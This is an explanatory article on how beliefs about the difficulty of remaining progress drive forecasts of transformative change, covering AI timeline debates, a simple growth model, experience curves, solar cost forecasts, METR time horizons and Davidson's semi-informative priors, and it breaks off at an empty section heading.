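# How beliefs about the difficulty of technological progress shape forecasts of transformative change

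## Where difficulty enters a forecast

A timeline forecast gives a date by which a stated technological or social outcome will have happened, or a probability for each date. People have made such forecasts about nanotechnology, life extension, energy, transport and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. The boldest concern transformative change, meaning economic and social change comparable to the industrial revolution. Any timeline forecast depends on how hard the forecaster thinks the remaining progress will be. That judgement covers how much work is left, whether it gets easier or harder as it goes on, and how long people take to put an invention to use. Forecasters often leave it unstated, and two who agree about nearly everything they can observe can still differ by decades.

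In November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil spent three hours debating in writing when AI systems would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time, Cotra at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation) and Erdil at Epoch (a research group that tracks trends in AI). *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, gives each person's median, the point at which an earlier and a later arrival seemed equally likely. The medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

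Erdil had seen reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could hardly play tic-tac-toe, and he took this as an example of the bizarre gaps he expected AI systems to still have ten years later. Another participant suspected that the model just had trouble reading a board written as a line of text, and that a little training would fix it. The failure is compatible with either interpretation.

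The larger disagreement was over whether computing power is the right measure. All three gave weight to models that estimate how much calculation it takes to train a capable enough system and when anyone will be able to afford that much. Kokotajlo put the requirement a few powers of ten below Cotra's figure. Erdil gave such models only a 50% chance of capturing all or most of what matters. He said that if he had been sure of them, his forecast would have been close to Cotra's. But if they were wrong, he saw no other clear path, so he fell back on the long timescales that suit a technology that seems possible but that nobody has a plan for building. Another participant asked why the engineering should take thirty years after 2030 and not 300, or 3. Erdil answered that his median reflected the odds he would bet at, based on intuition, and that he saw a one in three chance of it taking more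 than 75 years.

In 2023 Erdil guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and that a leading laboratory might earn some $30 billion a year in ten. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a conversation with Barnett recorded in early 2025, he called both guesses too pessimistic and shortened his timeline from forty years to about thirty. (By August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year, as The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*.) Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, put Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work at 2045.

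That is still a long way from four years, and Erdil explains the difference in terms of difficulty. In programming competitions, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world. He saw much slower progress in what he called agency, the ability to carry out a plan, change it when circumstances change, and do simple things competently for a long time. Anthropic's model Claude had read many walkthroughs of a Pokémon game and still needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Erdil judges how far AI still has to go by its agency, because he thinks most paid work depends on it. Cotra, looking back about a year after the debate, was more impressed by progress in agency. AI agents had improved on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and she shortened her forecast substantially.

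### Which outcome the date refers to

Some disagreements disappear once both parties specify which event they are dating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, separates three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and ways of working incorporate the capability. Transformation begins when measurable effects appear in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be right. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says common errors include using the same words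 to forecast very different things and forecasting what could happen when asked what will happen.

Kokotajlo's estimate of four years referred to capability. In the comments beneath *AI Timelines*, he distinguished AI that can do 99% of remote tasks, AI that can overpower humanity, AI that can do 99% of all tasks including physical ones, and AI that is actually doing them. He guessed that the first three would arrive within a year of each other, possibly within a month, but that actually replacing human work would probably take longer.

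Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague at Epoch, gave a median of 10 to 15 years or even less for the capabilities that could support economic growth of 30% a year, but 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. The second median was later because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even from machines as good as humans at everything. If growth has a 75% chance of following the capability, the chance of growth reaches one half only when the chance of the capability reaches two thirds (0.5 divided by 0.75). Doubt about the last stage therefore delays the median even for someone who expects growth, if it comes, to follow without delay.

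Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The definition of FAOL covers only what machines could do, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring deployment as well. Slow adoption therefore cannot explain why researchers surveyed in 2023 gave medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

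### A simple model of the date

Call the remaining distance D: the progress still needed before the outcome, in whatever unit the forecaster prefers. The technology now covers r units a year, and that rate itself grows by a fraction g each year. After t years the rate is r·e^(gt), so the distance covered by year T is r(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to D and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gD/r) / g

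If the outcome is a change in society and not just a capability, the forecaster adds a lag L for diffusion, which includes both the spread of the technology through firms, households and public bodies and the reorganisation this requires. The change is then forecast to be T + L years away.

The ratio D/r is the time the job would take at today's pace. Suppose a forecaster estimates it at 100 years but has underestimated the problem, and the true figure is 1,000 years.

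| Growth in the rate of progress, per year | Years needed if D/r = 100 | Years needed if D/r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | never | never |
| −0.5% | 139 | never |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 7% | 30 | 61 |
| 20% | 15 | 27 |

The answer can be "never" because, when the rate of progress shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the total distance the technology will ever cover is finite. It equals r divided by the rate of shrinkage. At a decline of 1% a year, that total is exactly 100 years' worth of progress at today's pace, so the technology gets ever closer to the goal without reaching it. A decline of half a percent allows 200 years' worth, which is enough for the easier problem but far short of what the harder one requires.

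With no growth, a tenfold error about distance raises the time needed from 100 years to 1,000. At 7% growth, the same error adds 31 years. A tenfold error about growth adds more. If growth is actually 0.7%, the original problem takes 76 years instead of 30. Growth also matters more when the errors are smaller. Starting from 7%, halving the growth adds 13 years, compared with 9 for doubling the distance.

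If acceleration is substantial, an error about distance matters less than an error about growth. With D/r at 100 years, doubling the distance and halving the growth lengthen the forecast equally when growth is 4% a year. Below that rate, an error about distance matters more, so a forecaster who expects slow acceleration needs to estimate the distance carefully.

The growth figure g also depends on the unit used to measure distance. If the speed of computer chips doubles every two years, progress accelerates when measured in calculations per second but is constant, with g equal to zero, when measured in doublings. Two forecasters using different units will get the same date if each is consistent. They will go wrong if one uses the other's growth figure, or if what they care about, such as the chip's usefulness, follows neither unit.

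The formula also helps with a disagreement over Hofstadter's law in the 2023 debate. The law is the half-joking rule that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for the rule. Kokotajlo thought the other two wanted to multiply their forecasts to allow for unforeseen trouble, whereas he wanted to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to adjust a measured trend. Nobody, he said, looks at decades of steady improvement in chips and halves the slope to be safe. The reply was that adding a fixed number of years is a poor method without a strong reason specific to the field.

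Multiplying a forecast and adding years to it suit different beliefs about growth. If progress is constant and unforeseen trouble doubles the distance, the time also doubles, so multiplying is right. If progress accelerates at 20% a year, doubling a distance of 100 years at the current pace adds only a little over three years, about what Kokotajlo allowed. For the time to double in that case, the trouble would have to halve both the current rate of progress, r, and its growth rate, g. A forecaster who multiplies therefore assumes that trouble slows the whole process. Kokotajlo's addition assumes that trouble only increases the distance while progress keeps accelerating, and he needs evidence for that acceleration.

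### What a forecaster has to assume

A forecast date for transformative change depends on five assumptions: the present rate of progress (r), the distance (D), the returns to research, bottlenecks, and the diffusion lag (L). The returns to research are the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Together with the growth of that effort, they determine g. A bottleneck is a slow step or scarce input that limits the whole process however fast the other parts become. The formula has no term for bottlenecks, so a forecaster who expects one has to lower r or g, or stop the curve partway.

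Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AI to three questions, which fit the terms of the model fairly well. The first, whether larger versions of present systems will be enough, concerns D. The second, how fast capabilities improve once AI does AI research, concerns g and bottlenecks. The third, how quickly the economy then changes, concerns L. Even the two best-known opposing camps agree on some of this. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the camp behind the *AI 2027* scenario accepts that AI scores better on tests than it performs in real use, but disagrees with its critics about how large the gap is.

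L can be long enough for the stages to overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a median of four years between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. It gives a longer time for diffusion, so in most cases superhuman systems would arrive before human-level ones have finished spreading.

Technical difficulty and institutional inertia can each affect both T and L. Technical difficulty is what would remain hard even if everyone involved wanted the technology to work and were free to act as they liked. Institutional inertia is delay from laws, organisations, habits and failures of coordination. Erdil expected a lag of a few years, perhaps ten, even if someone produced perfect digital copies of productive workers, because people would not start using them at once. That inertia belongs in L, but inertia also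 affects T when a regulator holds up research, which lowers r before there is anything to adopt. Kokotajlo admitted to assuming that governments and companies would delay matters by no more than a year. Technical difficulty also affects L, since physical work needs robots that somebody has to design and build.

All five assumptions also involve a distinction between actual and perceived difficulty. A problem's actual difficulty determines when the outcome arrives, but a forecaster can use only perceived difficulty, and the two can differ even for people who use the technology directly. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers used AI tools from early 2025. The developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had worked 19% slower. The trial covered one kind of worker and tools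 that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about AI today. It does show that people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work.

Perceptions can also shift quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. Four leading laboratories each released a major new model between mid-November and mid-December, so his change of view may reflect a real change in the tools as much as a correction of his earlier opinion.

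## Extending measured rates of progress

Forecasters can estimate the pace of future progress by measuring how fast a technology has improved and assuming that it will keep improving at that rate. To predict a date, they choose a measure of performance, fit a curve to its past values, choose a threshold that represents the outcome, and extend the curve until it reaches the threshold.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the past decline in solar module prices to project future prices. In 2013 dollars, the price per watt of capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. They fitted a curve to the last 33 years of price changes and found a decline of about 10% a year. They then compared solar with a hypothetical rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. At 10% a year, solar would take about 11 years to fall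 to a third of its 2013 price, so it would match the rival in 2024.

The curve they used is a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−kt)

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and k is the rate of decline. If C* is the threshold, the time needed to reach it is

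T = ln(C₀/C*) / k

For solar, T = ln(C₀/C*)/k = ln 3/0.10, or 11 years. This is the earlier formula for T without acceleration (g = 0), with ln(C₀/C*) as the remaining distance D and k as the rate r.

Theodore Wright proposed a different law in 1936, after studying the cost of aircraft. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w is a constant for each technology. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Economists call this relationship an experience curve.

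The two laws give the same date if cumulative production grows exponentially at a constant rate q, because cost then falls at a constant rate k = wq under Wright's law, as it does under Moore's law. If q halves, the time solar needs to match its rival's cost doubles from 11 years to 22 under Wright's law, but stays at 11 under Moore's law. A forecaster who uses Wright's law must therefore also forecast production, and allow for the fact that governments could bring the date forward by buying more panels.

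### Tests on past technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each law to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. This test, called hindcasting, is stricter than checking how well a curve fits data the forecaster has already seen. A law that combined Moore's and Wright's fitted the known data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

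Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was almost as accurate because production of nearly every technology in the sample had grown roughly exponentially. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law was too optimistic about a technology, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

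Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast, with the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rising by about 0.025 a year. Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents (a factor of two), and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents (a factor of about five).

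Farmer and Lafond explained why errors grow this way. The usual method treats the trend as a fixed line and each year's cost as a random departure from it, so an unusually expensive year has no lasting effect. They assumed instead that each year's cost equals the previous year's cost, plus an average change, plus a random shock. A shock then carries over into every later year. Shocks accumulate as the forecast gets longer, and any mistake about the average change also adds up year after year. With n yearly changes to learn from, the squared error of a forecast h years ahead is roughly proportional to

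h + h²/n

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistake about the average. The table shows the square root of this formula, which is the typical size of the error in units of one year's typical shock. It leaves out a correction that matters mainly when there are few data points.

| Length of forecast | 5 years of past changes | 16 years | 33 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
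| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

They checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as if shocks were independent, because good years tend to follow good years. Longer histories gave better forecasts. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but at longer range progress was slightly slower than forecast.

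Even a well-tested method leaves a lot of uncertainty about dates. A typical yearly shock to solar prices was about 15%, or a year and a half of average progress. Forecasting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to be much cheaper by 2030, but they gave a 5% chance that the price would not have fallen at all. Their figures imply a standard deviation of a factor of about 2.8 in the 2030 price, which is about ten years of progress at solar's average rate. A forecast of when solar will reach a given price around 2030 could therefore easily be wrong by a decade. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil have extended exponential curves much further than this.

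Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Their test shows that technologies that have been getting cheaper tend to keep getting cheaper, but it doesn't help a forecaster guess whether a technology with no such record will start to improve. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, classify most technologies as having roughly constant costs. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

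### Solar power as a test case

Climate policy relies on models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine teams that build such models, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

The average projected decline of 2.6% a year would have cut the cost of solar by 23% over ten years, but the actual decline of 15% a year cut it by 80%. The average projection for 2020 was nearly four times too high. At 2.6% a year, solar would have needed about 62 years to get as cheap as it became in ten. Extending the long-run decline of about 10% a year would also have given too high a cost for 2020, but less than twice the actual one. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law came much closer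 to the 2020 cost than any of the models did.

The modelling teams called their results projections, not forecasts, and many of them used Wright's law too. But their models calculate the cheapest way to supply energy, often assuming perfect knowledge of future costs. If building solar panels makes them cheaper, the calculated plan will add panels faster than any real industry could build them. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar could spread and set a floor on its cost. Real costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors, and they blame the limits for much of the error. In setting the limits, the modellers assumed that progress would soon become hard, without any measurements showing that it had.

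Forecasts have been too pessimistic about solar and some other energy technologies, but too optimistic about American nuclear power. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, includes a test in which both experts and formulas underestimated how fast the costs of six energy technologies would fall. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear power's cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

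Forecasts of global solar installations have also been too low. pv magazine described a study of every edition of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. The study found that projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but that those for renewable energy largely underestimated its growth, especially for solar. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that annual solar installations would level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. They reached about 135 gigawatts in 2020. PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* puts the 2024 figure at 553 gigawatts, more than four times what Wood Mackenzie expected.

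In an IEA scenario with especially high use of renewables, solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond compared it with a simple extension of past growth, in which solar energy reached 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. Lesso Solar's *IEA global solar power generation to grow by 30% in 2024*, a manufacturer's summary of IEA figures, puts solar at 5% of electricity in 2023 and 7% in 2024. If its share rises by only two percentage points a year, it will reach 16% around 2029, about two decades earlier than in the IEA's optimistic scenario.

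Simply extending the past growth rate will also give wrong forecasts, but these will be too high. Solar generation had grown by an average of 44% a year over three decades, according to Way and colleagues, but it grew by 30% in 2024. Growth had slowed, though far less than the official forecasts had assumed. The IEA expected solar generation to grow by about 1,800 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027, from just over 2,000 in 2024. That would bring it to about 13% of the electricity the world used in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

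The agency's recent forecasts again assume that installations will stay near their present level. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports another record year, while TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives averages of 540 and 650 gigawatts a year for the agency's two main scenarios. The agency has also cut its forecast for renewables in 2025–30 by 5%, mainly because it expects less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The agency's forecasting record is a reason to doubt these forecasts, but they could be right. China installed more than half of the new capacity in 2025, when its developers were hurrying to finish projects before less generous payment rules took effect, so some of that capacity may otherwise have been installed in later years.

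### The time horizon of AI systems

AI has no obvious equivalent of dollars per watt. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour time horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, or fail at it.

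METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses more tasks than the original version, estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in 2025. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the start date of the data. The table uses METR's three growth estimates to calculate how long it would take to go from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours (about a working month), which requires 3.4 doublings.

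| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 445 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300 days |

METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. Counting from that month, the time horizon would reach one month in January 2027 at the fastest rate and in January 2028 at the slowest. The gap is wider for longer time horizons. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, which would take about 620 days at the fastest rate and 1,365 at the slowest.

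Farmer and Lafond's results favour the longer window, because more data give a better estimate of the average rate, but only if the rate has stayed much the same. If a new way of training AI has sped up progress since 2024, the older data are a poor guide to the current rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that growth has risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold now, but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Companies can increase spending on this training very quickly while it is a small part of their budget for computing power. Once it is a large part, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget. If that is right, the recent rate is real but temporary, and extending it for several years would give dates that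 are too early.

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a correction that lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays reaching any threshold by about a month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest. The correction also makes the trend slightly less steep, because it lowers the newest values most. If it affected only the last point of a two-year trend, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93, a much smaller difference than the choice of window makes.

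Later estimates fall between METR's extremes. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the time horizon at an 80% success rate. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated about four months. At four months per doubling, a time horizon takes a little over 400 days to grow from 16 to 167 hours.

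All these calculations start from a value at the edge of what METR can measure reliably. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. When a system completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends on the few longest tasks or lies beyond all of them. If the true value in March was 32 hours rather than 16, a one-month time horizon is one doubling closer and would arrive three to six months earlier. To find out, METR needs longer tasks, and each one requires a skilled person to spend days or weeks on it.

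### Where the method breaks down

A test with a maximum score can hide progress. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% correctly in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. Scores can hardly rise further, so the curve has to flatten even if the models keep getting better. Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability if test questions are in the training data or developers train their models for the test. One advantage of the time horizon is that it has no maximum in principle, but in practice the length of the longest test tasks limits what it can measure.

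The measure may also leave out part of what matters. Modules are only part of the cost of solar power. Installation and other equipment got cheaper more slowly, and storage becomes important once solar supplies much of a grid. A forecaster who extends the price of modules may predict that price correctly and still give too early a date for cheap, reliable solar electricity. Other measures miss changes in quality. The television sets in Farmer and Lafond's data got cheaper while their quality improved dramatically, so their price understates the progress. A steady curve may also depend on inputs that can't keep growing, such as the research effort behind Moore's law.

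The use of a technology usually grows along an S-curve, exponentially at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start. Ordinary yearly fluctuations can hide such a small change, so early data are almost no help in estimating the ceiling. The solar forecasters were right to expect a slowdown eventually, but the data gave them no reason to expect it so soon. Anyone who predicts that AI progress is about to level off needs evidence about the ceiling, such as a shortage of some input, because knowing that every S-curve flattens isn't enough to predict when this one will.

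Extending a trend also can't predict a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the histories of 37 technological trends. Katja Grace's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), counts ten events that each clearly brought more progress at once than another century of the earlier trend would have. One was the first nuclear weapon, which released vastly more energy for its weight than any earlier explosive. Because the group was looking for jumps, ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common they are. Farmer and Lafond's data also include abrupt changes of trend, but these were not large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts. For a technology with a steady record, the possibility of a jump is a reason to allow some chance of a much earlier date, but a poor reason to move the central estimate very far.

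A forecast may accurately predict when a technology will reach a threshold, but reaching it may not bring about the expected change. By 2014, solar power was competing on price with new fossil and nuclear plants in some places, yet ten years later it supplied only 7% of the world's electricity. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the IEA expects solar to become the largest source of electricity by 2033, almost twenty years after it was competing on price in those places.

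A time horizon of 167 hours might have a similarly delayed effect. An AI system with that horizon completes month-long tasks only half the time, and an employer may need a skilled person to check whether it succeeded. If employers will rely on a system only at an 80% success rate, and its time horizon at that rate is a quarter as long, they have to wait for two more doublings. That adds about six months at the fastest rate of progress and thirteen at the slowest. Many jobs also can't be divided into separate tasks with a clear test of success, and it is uncertain whether any time horizon would be long enough for those jobs.

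## Forecasting when nobody knows how hard the problem is

A forecaster can extend a trend only if some trend leads towards the goal. Nobody knows, even to the nearest power of ten, how much work it will take to build an economical fusion reactor or to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Erdil relied on intuition when he faced this kind of uncertainty in the 2023 debate. Forecasters who use more explicit methods still don't know how hard the problem is, but they have to state their assumption about its difficulty and can calculate how much that assumption moves the date.

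### Treating each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much effort the field was making and that it had not yet succeeded. He asked what that person should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's prior is "semi-informative" because it uses the history of other technologies but ignores how AI systems work and how good they have become.

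He divides the effort into trials, such as calendar years, and assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in n trials and nothing else is known, its chance in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and 20% by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and rises to 99% if trials are monthly.

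Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, p, which expresses how easy the problem looked before anyone had tried. The forecaster also chooses a start date, which determines how many failures to count. Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. At the value Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply their separate chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

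m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Counting from 1956, 70 years had passed without AGI by 2026. The chance of AGI within ten more years is then 5.6% if p is 1/100 and 0.9% if p is 1/1,000. Two people whose values of p differed tenfold in 1956 would still make forecasts that differ sixfold after 70 years of failure, so the choice of p matters more than anything else in the calculation.

To choose p, Davidson looked at four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some way.

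| Reference class | Davidson's estimate of p, per year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

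He listed 11 scientific and technical successes for the first class, which took a median of 75 years. He then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least relevant. He called all four arguments weak and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The central value gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

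The second class works as a check on the method. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the announcement of Davidson's work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or to life extension fast enough to outpace ageing. Davidson assumed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If all ten had the same history as AI and p was 1/300, the expected number to arrive by 2036 would be about 0.4, which is believable. With forty technologies, it would be 1.7, which is harder to believe. The check therefore depends on how many technologies the forecaster lists, and the method doesn't specify that number.

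### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He chose the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would have the same prospects as in the first version.

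AI research has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, and at that rate each calendar year counts as two and a half ordinary ones. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 then count as 40, and the chance of AGI in that period rises from 4% to 8%. Past years without AGI also count two and a half times as much, but the chance still rises because 1/p stays at 300. The median wait from 2026 falls from 369 years to about 190.

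If effort grows at a constant rate throughout, a higher rate increases n and m in proportion, and the chance can't exceed m/(n + m), which stays at 20% for 2020 to 2036. To get a higher figure, a forecaster has to assume that growth will speed up or that the relevant effort began later than 1956.

Davidson's third version does both. It defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest system. He also gave half the weight to a recent start date, reasoning that earlier failures are poor evidence because computers were not powerful enough to match a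 brain. His central estimate was 15%.

Davidson averaged the versions of his prior, allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and a 20% chance by 2100. He thought his near-term figures were somewhat too high because the method doesn't account for how far the AI systems of 2021 clearly were from AGI. It also doesn't account for the later growth in time horizons, which is a reason to raise the estimate. Anyone who starts from his prior has to adjust for such evidence afterwards.

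### Spreading the difficulty over powers of ten

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled difficulty as a threshold. In his model, people solve a problem once their total effort reaches some amount D, and get nothing before that. He considered problems where nobody knows even roughly how large D is. As a rule of thumb, he suggested giving no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance of containing D.

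The simplest way to express such ignorance is to spread belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of effort is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem needs somewhere between one and a thousand times the effort already spent on it, and each doubling of total effort in that range is equally likely to solve it. The first doubling then has a chance of ln 2/ln 1,000, or 10%. An even chance requires about 32 times the present total, or five doublings. How long this takes depends on how fast effort grows. In the table, the field in the first row has stayed the same size for 50 years.

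| Growth of total effort | Chance of success within 10 years | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of work every year | 2.6% | 1,530 |
| 2% a year | 2.9% | 174 |
| 10% a year | 14% | 36 |
| 50% a year | 59% | 8.5 |

When a field does the same amount of work every year, each doubling of its total effort takes twice as long as the one before. But when total effort grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time, so a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over powers of ten of required effort also spreads it evenly over years. At 50% growth a year, total effort increases a thousandfold in about 17 years, enough to cover a thousandfold range of difficulty. A forecaster with almost no idea how hard the problem is can then give a fairly narrow range of dates, but only if growth lasts that long. A field can't multiply its researchers a thousandfold in 17 years, though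 its computing power may be able to grow that fast for a while.

The upper limit y is also a guess. If the range is a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, the first doubling has a 5% chance of success instead of 10%. Knowledge of the problem can also change the shape of the distribution. A project that includes a lot of predictable work can't finish before that work is done, and a slow method that is certain to succeed limits how hard the problem can be. Nobody expects spending another $100 on fusion to solve it today, so the chance of success is close to zero for the next small amount of effort.

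### Turning difficulty into computation

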